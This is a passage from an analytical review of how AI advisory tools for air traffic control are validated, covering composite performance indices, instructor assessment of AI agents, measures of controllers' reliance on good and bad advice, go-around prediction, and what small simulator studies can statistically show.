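CODA's answer to so many measures is to combine them. The Human-Machine Performance Envelope is an index with three parts:

- The operator's mental state, from physiological indices of workload, vigilance, fatigue and stress.
- The interaction with the AI, from questionnaires on trust, acceptance, explanations and situation awareness.
- The results, from system logs of trajectories, safety and the number of instructions.

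Bonelli presents the index as the three parts joined by plus signs, with good human-AI teaming as the sum. The presentation gives no weights and no common scale, and an analyst needs both to calculate a score. One simple way to fill the gap, for illustration only, would be

H = w₁M + w₂I + w₃R,

where M, I and R are the three parts on a scale from 0 to 100 and the weights add up to 1.

| | Mental state | Interaction | Results | H, equal weights | H, weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
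|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Run B | 90 | 90 | 30 | 70 | 78 |

In run B the controller was calm and liked the tool, but two aircraft came too close. The two runs tie under equal weights, but run B scores higher under the other weights. This composite score lets the controller's calm and liking for the tool offset a loss of separation, and the choice of weights can decide which system looks better. Teams can avoid the most serious problems by making safety a condition that every run must meet and by always publishing the component scores alongside the total.

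A less obvious problem is circularity, because CODA uses the controller's mental state to decide when to hand over tasks, and the index then counts a good mental state as evidence of good teamwork. An assistant could raise the score by taking over so much traffic that the controller has little to do. The vigilance reading might reveal this, but only if it is accurate and has enough weight in the index. Bonelli calls the index a strong indicator of collaboration between controller and AI. Establishing that would require comparing it with an independent judgement of the same runs, and four controllers are few for such a comparison.

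The idea builds on the human performance envelope, a 1985 concept that describes the combinations of workload, stress, attention and similar factors within which a person performs acceptably. One bad factor can be harmless if the others compensate, while two moderately bad ones may together make performance unacceptable. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope via PID-LASSO* argues that no simple weighted sum can represent this. Its team instead used recent values of five EEG indices to predict the next value of each, with a statistical method that drops weak links. They then calculated how much each remaining link contributed on its own and how much only in combination with others.

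The controllers worked for eight minutes with extensive automation, eight with little, and eight with automation that malfunctioned. Envelope values correlated strongly with performance, and the five indices were more closely connected when performance was best. However, "performance" combined an expert's rating, the controller's satisfaction with their own work and the speed of answering the prompt, and did not include separation or delay. Some of the connections may also exist because two indices share frontal theta, and a connection that helps predict the next value does not prove that one factor causes another.

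### HAIKU's framework for human-AI teams

HAIKU, the project behind the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, began with the qualities it wanted to measure. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety* describes the project's provisional validation framework as a set of success criteria, constructs, metrics, measurement methods, instruments and protocols. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as trust. For a sequencing tool, the construct might be situation awareness, the metric might be the share of sequence changes a controller notices, and the instrument might be a question after each change. The protocol would specify when to ask it. Separating these parts makes a weak measurement easier to spot than it would be in a composite measure.

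According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the framework has eight constructs for human-AI teaming. The project mapped its design requirements onto them and completed a first round of validation for all six of its use cases by February 2024. The use cases ranged from an assistant for startled pilots to one that monitors the spread of infection in airports. A common framework helps when use cases vary this much, but a trust score that counts as good for the infection monitor would mean little for the pilot assistant.

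HAIKU also reviews designs with a list of questions. In *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) put 160 questions to a designer, a user, an AI developer and a human factors specialist as a group. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) presents a later version with 165 requirements in eight areas, which the project has applied to two cockpit assistants and one for a control tower. The review finds problems early and takes a few days.

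The questions do not measure performance, as the group's answers about the sequence assistant show. One question asks whether the display makes clear when the situation behind an alert has been resolved. The group answered yes, because arrows signal the new sequence, but added that some participants had missed the arrows in the first validation round. That caveat is the most useful evidence, and a count of yes answers would omit it. The group also judged the question about fatigue irrelevant because the tool requires no sustained performance, which is debatable for a controller who would use it for a whole shift. Kirwan and colleagues left several other answers open until the next validation round.

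### Instructors as assessors

Training colleges already employ people to assess controllers, and NATS, the main British air navigation service provider, used them to assess AI agents in work with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* adapts NATS's five-month basic course for new trainees, which has requirements set by UK regulation. The team kept four of the course's six competencies: safety, controlling, planning and coordination. It left out communication, because the agents send instructions through software, and human factors, which covers matters such as a trainee's attitude and resilience.

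Each agent worked three half-hour exercises that its developers had not seen. An instructor watched, graded each competency on a four-point scale and wrote a report explaining the grades. A certified assessor then considered all the reports together and decided whether each competency was satisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. An assessor may disregard one small slip but usually not a repeated fault in technique.

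The team tested two agents. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon uses optimisation to search for efficient conflict-free paths. The table shows whether the assessor found each competency satisfactory.

| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
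| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The safety column is the most instructive. The assessors recorded no loss of separation for Falcon and noted that Hawk had maintained separation throughout, so a count of losses would have given both agents a perfect score. But the assessors also found that Hawk had failed to *ensure* separation six times and had given one unsafe clearance. Instructors expect a controller to ensure separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if nobody says anything further. For example, if one aircraft must climb through the level of another, a controller can clear it to stop 1,000 feet below until the paths have crossed. An agent might clear it all the way up because its forecast has the two passing six miles apart. Both clearances usually keep the aircraft apart, but the second depends on the wind, the climb rate and the pilot's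 reaction time.

Written reasons also helped the developers. After the first round, assessors commented that Hawk's short-term plans did not always account for the wider traffic. The developers changed it to look for conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and its planning grade improved. The second round appears to have used the same three exercises, so some of the improvement may be specific to them.

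To check whether instructors agree, the team had at least seven of them grade each of 19 runs, some by agents and some by human trainees. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, and Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64. The two figures measure the same agreement, since with seven raters a mean correlation of 0.59 implies a W of about 0.65. Instructors agreed far more than chance would predict, and about as consistently on agents as on trainees. They still disagreed enough that a single instructor's grade should not decide anything important, so the separate assessor is a sensible precaution.

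Expert judges are biased towards familiar methods. Falcon got lower marks for controlling partly because its optimised paths did not resemble the techniques the college teaches. A familiar solution is an advantage when a controller must check advice in seconds, but if the marks are meant to measure safety alone, this bias could penalise a sound but unusual plan.

The NATS assessment tests whether an agent can control traffic competently. No controller received advice from the agent, had to judge that advice or took over from the agent, so even a pass in every competency would not establish that Hawk makes a good adviser. The method could be used to test this with a small change. Instructors could grade replays of controllers working with and without advice, not knowing which replays involved advice, and give the controller and the tool a single grade for the traffic they handled together.

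## Whether operators accept good advice and reject bad advice

A joint grade for a controller and a tool can show that they handled the traffic badly, but not whether the advice or the controller's response was at fault. To find out, a team has to sort individual decisions by whether the advice was right or wrong and whether the controller followed or overruled it.

| | Operator follows | Operator overrules |
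|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance, if the operator's own choice is right |

These four outcomes leave out what the operator would have done alone. A controller who accepts a good heading may have been about to give the same instruction anyway, in which case the tool contributed nothing. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore had people answer, see the advice and then answer again. They define two rates, which we can call the switch rate and the resistance rate:

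switch rate = wrong first answers that the person corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

resistance rate = right first answers that the person kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Both rates exclude cases where the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell which one the person relied on.

### The two rates in an example

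Suppose controllers judge whether each of 200 pairs of aircraft will lose separation if nobody intervenes. Running the simulator on without an instruction shows the correct answer. The controllers give a first answer, see the tool's answer and then give a final answer. The counts are invented.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 140 | 140 |
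| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | 200 | 173 |

The switch rate is 18 ÷ 30, or 60%, and the resistance rate is 15 ÷ 20, or 75%. Controllers alone were right in 160 cases (80%), the tool alone in 170 (85%) and the two together in 173 (86.5%).

The team was right in 13 more cases than the controllers alone, because the tool corrected 18 errors and caused 5. It was right in 3 more cases than the tool alone, because the controllers caught 15 bad answers and ignored 12 good ones. If the resistance rate fell to 50%, the team would be right in 168 cases, which is still more than the controllers alone but fewer than the tool alone. A trial that compared only work with and without the tool would appear successful at either resistance rate.

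The rates of resisting bad advice and switching to good advice need to be read together. A controller who always ignores the tool scores 100% on resistance and 0% on switching, and one who always obeys it scores the reverse. One who decides by coin toss scores about 50% on each. The two rates add up to about 100% in all three cases, so only a higher total shows that a controller can tell good advice from bad.

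Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to spot fake hotel reviews and arranged for half of the AI's advice to be wrong. Without explanations, people switched to correct advice 30% of the time (the switch rate) and resisted wrong advice 72% of the time (the resistance rate). They therefore gave in to wrong advice 28% of the time, about as often as they switched to correct advice, which means they were mostly sticking to their first answer. The team nevertheless took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced it, the switch rate rose to 39% and the resistance rate hardly changed, which suggests that people could then tell right advice from wrong to a small extent.

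Other experiments with explanations are less encouraging. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. Explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by two to four percentage points, but the study found no sign that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people were more willing to switch to correct advice when explanations contained examples than when they listed features. However, people shown examples were also less resistant to wrong advice than people given no explanation. Explanations can apparently make advice more persuasive, which helps when the advice is correct.

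It is uncertain how far any of this applies to controllers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Of these, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and about a third used a simulated AI. An experienced controller has much better grounds for overruling a suggested heading than a member of the public has for overruling an AI's verdict on a hotel review. Controllers also have less time to decide, and their mistakes can do more harm.

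### The operator alone, the tool alone and the team

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known comparison of human-AI teams with people alone and AI alone. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. The results were expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

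The average combines two opposite results. The team beat both people and the AI working alone when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but adding a person made the AI's results worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was 73% accurate, people alone 55% and the team 69%. On bird pictures, the AI was again 73% accurate, people 81% and the team 90%. Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

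Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they used AI agents to find and read the studies, and their October 2026 run covers 420 papers. Human-AI teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35), even though almost none of the studies were in the earlier set. The second figure rests on only 171 of 1,955 results, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations were associated with a larger gain over people alone, which the 2024 analysis had not found. The researchers treat the findings on divided work and explanations as leads for new experiments, since studies that divide the work may differ in other ways too.

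European validation exercises usually compare a reference scenario with a solution scenario, so they can show whether a tool helps controllers but not whether controllers improve on the tool. For conflict advice, a validation team could add the second comparison with little effort by letting the simulator carry out every proposal unedited and comparing the resulting separation and delay with those from the controllers' runs. If the tool alone did better on ordinary conflicts, the controller's contribution to conflict resolution would depend on the cases in which the tool is wrong, and the exercise would need enough of them. This result would not be a reason to remove the controller, who also deals with radio failures and sick passengers, which these measures leave out.

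### Three ways reliance goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. A controller may accept a proposed turn that creates a new conflict with a third aircraft, or may miss a conflict because the tool did not flag it. The second kind is harder to study because the tool makes no proposal, so there is no response to log.

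False alarms tend to make operators neglect valid warnings. A controller who has checked nine warnings and found nothing will probably check the tenth more slowly, or not at all. This is sensible given the controller's experience, so telling people to take every alert seriously is unlikely to change it. The developer has to reduce the number of false alarms or make them quicker to dismiss.

The third problem is that operators who only monitor lose situation awareness and vigilance, and their skills may fade too. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, note that British controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their authorisation for a sector. If an AI agent ran the sector and the controller only supervised, someone would have to decide whether those hours counted.

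Each problem needs its own kind of test. The examples below use the imaginary heading tool.

| Test | What happens in the run | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Planted error | The tool proposes a turn that solves one conflict and creates another | Whether the controller accepts it, and what the controller looked at first |
| Missing advice | The tool shows nothing for a real conflict | How much later the controller acts than in runs without the tool |
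| Sudden failure | The tool stops in heavy traffic, with or without a warning | Time until the controller has found every open conflict |
| Unfamiliar situation | A thunderstorm blocks a route that the tool keeps proposing | Whether the controller stops using that advice but still uses the rest |

Planted errors have to be believable, because an obvious one, such as a proposal to turn an aircraft straight into its neighbour, tests almost nothing. Better errors come from the tool's own record, such as the worst proposals it made during a month in shadow mode. Planted errors also have to be fairly rare, because controllers will start checking every proposal if they find that a quarter are bad. The first error each controller encounters is the most informative, since everyone is more careful afterwards. Researchers have also tested clinicians with deliberately wrong advice.

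The laboratory method of asking for a decision both before and after showing the advice does not work well in air traffic control. Controllers have to do the whole job before they see the advice, which defeats the purpose of the tool. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) recommends showing the advice before the controller decides. A team can instead have other controllers solve a disguised version of the same conflict without the tool. If nine in ten of them solve it safely, but only six in ten controllers do so after seeing a bad proposal, the proposal has probably misled about three in ten.

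Tests in nominal conditions cannot measure how well operators tell good advice from bad. Suppose eight controllers each work two runs with 20 proposals per run, and the tool is wrong 2% of the time. The exercise will contain about six wrong proposals, fewer than one per controller. If the tool makes no errors, the resistance rate is undefined because there are no wrong proposals to reject. The more accurate the tool, the less an ordinary simulation shows about what controllers do when it fails. CODA's plan had this weakness because it limited every objective to nominal conditions.

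### MAHALO and ARTIMATION

MAHALO is the most careful European experiment on why controllers accept or refuse conflict advice. Westin and colleagues paired each of three kinds of advice with each of three levels of explanation. Each controller saw all nine combinations in each of two conflicts, for 18 runs in total.

The kinds of advice differed in how closely they matched the controller's own habits. Four to six weeks before the main experiment, every participant solved six conflict scenarios by hand, six times each. The team had hoped to train a model for each person, but 36 solutions were too few, so it constructed the personal advice from patterns in each controller's solutions. A second type came from a model trained on the whole group. The third came from an algorithm that searched for the smallest detour that kept aircraft apart, regardless of controllers' habits.

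The lowest level of explanation showed controllers only a line for the proposed heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the highest added a sentence that included the AI's target separation distance. The team counterbalanced the order of the runs.

After discarding faulty data from two people, Westin and colleagues analysed data from 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The kind of advice affected how often controllers accepted it, how far they agreed with it and how similar they thought it was to their own solution. Separation distance was especially important for advice from the optimising algorithm, which controllers responded to better when its target distance was close to the one they preferred. Cocchioni and colleagues report that the level of explanation had no overall effect, although it made a difference in combination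 with the kind of advice.

MAHALO used the same two conflicts for all nine combinations. This made the combinations easier to compare, but it may have made the explanations look less useful than they are, because a controller seeing a conflict for the sixth or seventh time has little need of a diagram to understand it. The researchers had only three hours with each controller and could not add more scenarios. A bigger limitation here is that none of the combinations included deliberately wrong advice, so the study can show what makes controllers accept a proposal but not whether they would notice a bad one.

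ARTIMATION, a SESAR project that ran at about the same time, concentrated on explanation. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, tested 21 people at ENAC in what appears to be the same experiment that Cartocci and colleagues analysed for brain activity. A genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate solutions over many rounds, worked out how to resolve each conflict. Participants saw its answer in one of three forms:

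- The "black box" showed only the solution and the instructions to give.
- The heat map added green areas where aircraft could safely fly and red ones where they would conflict.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and the last moment to act.

For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the proposal for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they wanted and filled in a questionnaire. They worked through three conflicts with each form, the first as a warm-up.

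Surprisingly, participants found the solution easiest to understand with the black box, which gave no explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated ease of understanding in easy conflicts at 4.56 with the black box, 3.67 with the heat map and 3.56 with the storyboard. In hard conflicts the ratings were 3.89, 3.11 and 3.11. Participants also rated their understanding of why the algorithm had chosen the solution at 3.44 for all three forms in hard conflicts, so neither explanation helped there. They were slightly more confident using the tool with the heat map than with the black box (3.22 against 2.89), but less keen to use it in future (2.23 against 3.22).

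These scores call for some caution because almost all of the averages are multiples of one-ninth, which would be odd for 21 people and suggests that they describe only nine. The low interest in using the heat map also seems inconsistent with Cartocci and colleagues' finding that it made both experts and students more willing to use the system. Hurter and colleagues conclude only that explanations are not always necessary. Cocchioni and colleagues, who drew guidelines from both projects, suggest reserving explanations for planning and other work with less time pressure, and for moments when the controller and the system disagree.

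ARTIMATION can't provide the two reliance rates either, because participants saw the proposal before drawing their own solution. A participant whose solution matched the proposal may have been persuaded by it or may have thought of the same solution independently.

### Is acceptance worth aiming for?

A tool that imitated the controller perfectly could never correct a mistake, because it would make the same one. MAHALO's results may still tempt designers to build tools that imitate the controller. In the worked example, a perfect imitator would agree with every first answer. Controllers would accept all of its advice, and the team would be right in 160 of 200 cases, the same as without the tool. The tool might save effort, but its bad proposals would be the hardest to catch, since they would look like the controller's own work.

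A good argument for offering familiar solutions is that controllers can check them faster. In MUFASA, 16 controllers accepted disguised replays of their own solutions more often than other advice and answered them faster. An efficient proposal does no good if the controller rejects it for being strange. Cocchioni and colleagues report that controllers rejected some valid solutions only because they did not match the controllers' own strategy, and suggest that assessing such proposals could add to the workload.

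The sensible compromise is to personalise the choices that make little difference to safety. If turning either aircraft would work, the tool may as well propose the one this controller usually turns. If the controller habitually leaves too little room behind a climbing aircraft, the tool should not learn the habit. Cocchioni and colleagues similarly say that replicating human decisions should not be the only goal and that developers should judge personalised tools against performance targets. Their claim that a system does not necessarily need transparency as long as it is effective is less convincing, because controllers need to see the reasoning mainly when the system is not effective, and neither project tested that.

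The acceptance rate can help diagnose problems, but it is a poor success criterion. A low rate indicates that something is wrong with the advice, the timing or the display. A high rate could mean that the advice is excellent, that it fits controllers' habits or that nobody is checking it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* points out that research often confuses how people rely on advice with how good their decisions are. A validation plan can avoid this by setting separate criteria for good and bad proposals, such as "controllers accept at least 80% of the good ones and no more than 10% of the planted bad ones".

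### SafeOPS and the problem of rare events

In a go-around, the crew breaks off the landing approach and climbs away. The manoeuvre is routine, but it can cause trouble when another aircraft has just taken off from the same runway and the two routes cross. Beller, Humm and colleagues (2022) explain in *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* that the tower controller may learn of the go-around only when the departing aircraft is already rolling or airborne, and must then immediately separate the two aircraft and coordinate with neighbouring sectors. Their project, SafeOPS, tried to predict go-arounds a minute or two ahead.

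In Europe about 3 approaches in 1,000 end in a go-around, and this rarity makes it difficult to give useful alerts. A hypothetical tool might detect 80% of go-arounds and raise a false alarm on only 1% of normal landings. In 1,000 approaches it would give 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 correct alerts and 0.01 × 997 ≈ 10 false ones, so only about 19% of its alerts would be correct. Controllers would soon learn that most alerts are false. For 90% of alerts to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to less than 0.03%.

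CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows* reports that controllers would accept a tool that missed some go-arounds if the ones it predicted carried 90% confidence. The SafeOPS model, built from 227,044 approaches to Munich with 646 go-arounds, comes near this standard, but with a large trade-off. *Evaluating the Operational Impact of Tactics Enabled by an AI-Based Decision Support* (Beller, Özer and colleagues, 2023) gives the model's performance at three distances from the runway. The first two columns of figures come from that paper, and the last is calculated from what the controllers in that study did.

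| Distance from runway | Alerts that are correct | Go-arounds detected | Use to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 nautical miles | 91% | 8% | Can keep the departing aircraft off the runway |
| 4 nautical miles | 87% | 21% | Can hold the departing aircraft on the runway |
| 2 nautical miles | 88% | 34% | None, because the departing aircraft already has its take-off clearance |

The model detects the most go-arounds when its alerts come too late to help. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 129 go-arounds, a fifth of the total. If that is right, at four miles the model detected 27 of them, missed 102 and gave four false alerts. It gave only 11 alerts at six miles, so the 91% is a rough figure.

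Five controllers took part in the SafeOPS exercise between June and August 2022. They watched a simulated radar screen and gave instructions for one arriving and one departing aircraft in poor visibility. The team scripted the predictions and deliberately included false ones, which is rare in air traffic exercises.

Without a prediction, the two aircraft came within 1.93 nautical miles of each other, less than the required three, with less than 300 metres between them vertically, and the controller had to take six actions. With a correct prediction at four miles, the controller withheld the take-off clearance, told the arriving aircraft to go around and then released the departure. The two aircraft stayed more than 1,000 metres apart vertically whenever they were within three miles of each other, and the controller needed only four actions.

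A false prediction at four miles led to the same sequence. The departing aircraft was standing on the runway, so the controller had to send the arriving aircraft around although it would have landed normally, and the alert thus caused the go-around it had predicted. Beller and colleagues count this as lost capacity and extra work, with no harm to separation. The false alert would also distort later monitoring of the tool, because the airport's records would show an alert followed by a go-around, which would be counted as a success. At six miles, a false alert only wasted a departure slot.

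The exercise did a good job of exploring which tactics a prediction makes possible, but it did not test whether controllers rely on the tool appropriately. The team assumed that controllers would be willing to use the predictions and left human factors for later. It also skipped go-arounds that the tool fails to predict, assuming they would resemble today's operations without a tool. This is probably the study's weakest assumption, because a controller who has used the tool for a year may begin to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the aircraft will land, and the model at four miles misses about four go-arounds in five. SafeOPS's *Risk Framework for AI-based predictions* rates excessive confidence in the predictions as highly unlikely, but that is an estimate from a risk model, and the exercise provided no evidence either way.

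Testing it would be difficult. At the rate in the test set, the tool would give an alert at four miles about once in 1,500 approaches, or once in 50 hours on a runway with 30 landings an hour. A team can put five go-arounds into an afternoon, but then controllers will expect them. One partial remedy is to run long sessions of normal landings and plant a single missed go-around near the end, with a different controller each time, but this takes a lot of simulator time for each result. Beller, Özer and colleagues (2024), in *Subset Simulation Based Operational Risk Assessment of Procedures for Go-Around Handling*, used automated simulation of the new procedures instead, because they could run so few trials with people. Such a simulation has the controller's response built in, so it cannot reveal an unexpected one.

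### Knowing where a tool fails

Controllers already work with tools that make mistakes. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed two British operations rooms and trainee sessions and held discussions of about an hour with 12 controllers. One said that "at least half" of the potential conflicts shown by a conflict detection tool were never conflicts, so the skill lay in weeding those out. Another considered 90% of a tool's output "spot on" and knew from experience when to be careful with the rest. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that a tool can be useful without being fully dependable, provided controllers can recognise the situations where it is weak.

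Their 2026 article describes how controllers do this. They remember awkward cases from their own work or from colleagues, they understand roughly how the tool calculates its answer, and they compare it with other tools when in doubt. They are also trained never to rely on tools alone. Controllers share much of this knowledge informally within their watch, the group that works the same shifts.

Interviews are good evidence of how controllers handle the faults they know about, but they reveal much less about faults that nobody noticed. The tools in these studies have also been in service long enough for people to learn how they usually behave. Retraining an AI model may remove an old weakness and introduce a new one, and the watch's experience would then lead controllers to look for errors in the wrong places.

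Validation exercises seldom give controllers time to learn a tool's weaknesses. After a day's training, participants may accept a bad proposal that they would catch after six months, or may check everything because the tool is new. The team can make up for some of this by teaching the known weaknesses beforehand, with replays of real failures. It should then plant some errors that the training covered and some that it did not. Controllers who have been taught that the heading tool misjudges climbing aircraft should catch a bad proposal of that kind. The team can better judge what will happen when the tool fails in a new way by counting how many also catch a bad turn near a thunderstorm, which nobody warned them about.

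## What small samples and simulators can prove

Suppose an AI tool suggests a bad turn near a thunderstorm to eight controllers who haven't been told to expect one, and all eight reject it. Even if 31% of all controllers would accept such a turn, a group of eight would reject it unanimously about one time in 20. Most air traffic exercises have only a handful of participants and a few dozen hours of traffic, so a team should work out beforehand what a good result could rule out.

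### Three out of four

Each of CODA's ten human performance criteria requires 60% favourable feedback, which means three of its four controllers if each person counts once. If the assistant made no difference and every answer were a coin toss, 5 of the 16 equally likely outcomes would contain enough favourable answers to pass (four with exactly three and one with all four). A useless assistant would therefore meet any given criterion 31% of the time.

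Adding controllers only slowly reduces the chance of reaching the 60% threshold by luck, because 60% is close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. A fifth controller would even raise that chance, since three favourable answers would still be enough.

| Controllers | Favourable answers needed | Chance of passing by coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 31% |
| 5 | 3 | 50% |
| 20 | 12 | 25% |
| 50 | 30 | 10% |
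| 100 | 60 | 3% |

A good tool can also miss the threshold. If 70% of all controllers would welcome the assistant, a panel of four would still reject it 35% of the time.

With ten criteria, a team should expect about three to pass by luck. If the ten answers were unrelated, at least one criterion would pass by luck 98% of the time, but all ten would pass only about once in 110,000 attempts, so passing all ten would be very strong evidence. However, the same four people answer all ten questions, and a controller who likes the assistant will probably be positive about workload, stress and attention alike. In the extreme case, each controller gives the same answer to all ten questions, so the criteria pass or fail together. The chance of passing all ten by luck is then 31%, the same as for a single criterion.

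The true figure lies between these extremes, but a sample of four people is too small to show where. It is better to choose one or two main criteria in advance and treat the rest as descriptive.

### Forty hours without an incident

Surgeons have a similar problem when a new operation has not yet caused a complication. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple formula, which statisticians call the rule of three. If none of n patients has had a complication, the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk is about 3/n, provided n is more than 30.

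If losses of separation happen independently at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours of traffic is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so n hours without a loss exclude only rates above about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Forty such hours exclude only rates above 0.075 per hour, or about one loss of separation every 13 hours, which would be unacceptable in any control centre.

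Real safety targets are far stricter. EUROCONTROL's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in ATM* (2001) limited air traffic management's direct contribution to at most 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour. EU law has since replaced that document, but the figure is still a useful benchmark. *Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, a draft guidance document, gives a similar figure of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ in an illustrative calculation. A 2005 NLR study applied a target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour to vertical collision risk alone.

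Separation infringements are more common than accidents. EASA reported at most about 200 infringements per million flight hours in its member states' airspace in 2010–2014. The table shows how much incident-free traffic a team would need to rule out each rate, assuming a sector that always contains 15 aircraft.

| Rate to exclude | Clean flight hours needed | Clean hours in the sector |
|---|---|---|
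| 200 infringements per million flight hours | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour | 194 million | 13 million (nearly 1,500 years) |
| 5 × 10⁻⁹ vertical collisions per flight hour | 600 million | 40 million (over 4,500 years) |

EUROCONTROL set the accident limit for the whole air traffic system and expects providers to divide it among the system's parts, so the tool's own share would be smaller still.

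The rule of three also overstates what a simulation shows, because the hours are not independent. Four controllers working ten hours each are a sample of only four people. If one controller in five would misuse the tool, there is a 41% chance that none of the four would. Similarly, 40 hours simulated in good weather provide no evidence about performance in thunderstorms.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against relying too heavily on the upper limit, because it can make comparisons incoherent. For example, an old tool with 400 failure-free hours gets a limit ten times lower than a new one with 40, only because it has been tested for longer. The paper also notes that combining several such limits makes an estimate more pessimistic than the 5% level suggests.

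*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", meaning that analysts should combine the new data with everything else they know. Suppose earlier experience with similar tools counts as one loss of separation in 500 hours. Adding 40 hours without a loss changes the estimate to one in 540. This is more sensible than one in 13, but nearly all of it comes from the earlier experience, so the team has to explain why the old tools resemble the new one. That may be difficult for an AI tool that changes what the controller does.

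### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

CODA's safety criterion is that the assistant "maintains the level of safety". Finding no statistically significant difference between runs with and without the tool in a small exercise is not enough to show this, because small exercises rarely produce significant differences, whether or not the tool is safe.

Imagine four controllers who, on average, act four minutes before a predicted loss of separation, both with and without the heading tool. The average difference is zero. Some controllers act earlier with the tool and others later, with a standard deviation of 40 seconds. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference is then

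0 ± 3.18 × 40 ÷ √4 = ±64 seconds,

where 3.18 is the usual multiplier for a sample of four. The test finds no significant difference, yet the data are compatible with a tool that makes controllers act a full minute later.

A non-inferiority test requires the team to show that any harm is small. Before the exercise, the team sets a margin, which is the largest deterioration it would accept. The tool passes only if the whole confidence interval is better than that margin. If the margin is a delay of 20 seconds, the tool in this example fails because the interval includes delays of up to 64 seconds. The exercise was too small to rule out an unacceptable delay, but it did not show that the tool is unsafe.

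A rough formula for the number of controllers, when each works both with and without the tool, is

n ≈ 7.84 × (standard deviation ÷ margin)².

The factor of 7.84 gives an 80% chance of passing if the tool makes no difference. With a standard deviation of 40 seconds and a margin of 20, the study needs 31 controllers, or about 34 after a correction for small samples. Halving the margin to 10 seconds raises this to about 125. If the tool delays controllers by 5 seconds, the 20-second margin requires about 56. Large clinical trials reach such numbers, but a study of that size would need a good part of a control centre's staff.

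The team should base the margin on operational needs. If crews need a minute to acknowledge an instruction and begin a turn, the team can work out how much delay would leave them too little time. It shouldn't choose a wide margin just because eight controllers are too few to test a narrower one.

Even this approach is impractical for rare events. If a sector has one infringement every 330 hours, the team would need about 21,000 hours of traffic with the tool and as many without it to rule out a 50% increase. The team therefore has to measure more frequent events, such as late responses or conflicts that controllers create by accident.

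### How a simulator changes behaviour

The DLR exercise with one and two controllers shows how far a simulator can depart from normal operations. Pairs of controllers had seven infringements in less than nine hours of analysed traffic. At EASA's rate of 200 per million flight hours, a sector with 15 aircraft at a time would have about one every 330 hours. The unfamiliar sector and scripted problems made a high rate likely, so the exercise's rate can't be used to predict the rate in service.

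A difference between two simulator conditions is more likely to carry over to real operations than a result from either condition alone, because both share the same artificial features. This only works if those features affect both conditions equally, and with AI advice they often won't. Controllers who know that researchers are watching, and who have already handled several emergencies that morning, will probably check the AI's proposals more carefully than they would on a normal shift, which makes over-reliance look rarer than it is. The run without the tool has no proposals to check, so comparing the two runs doesn't remove this bias.

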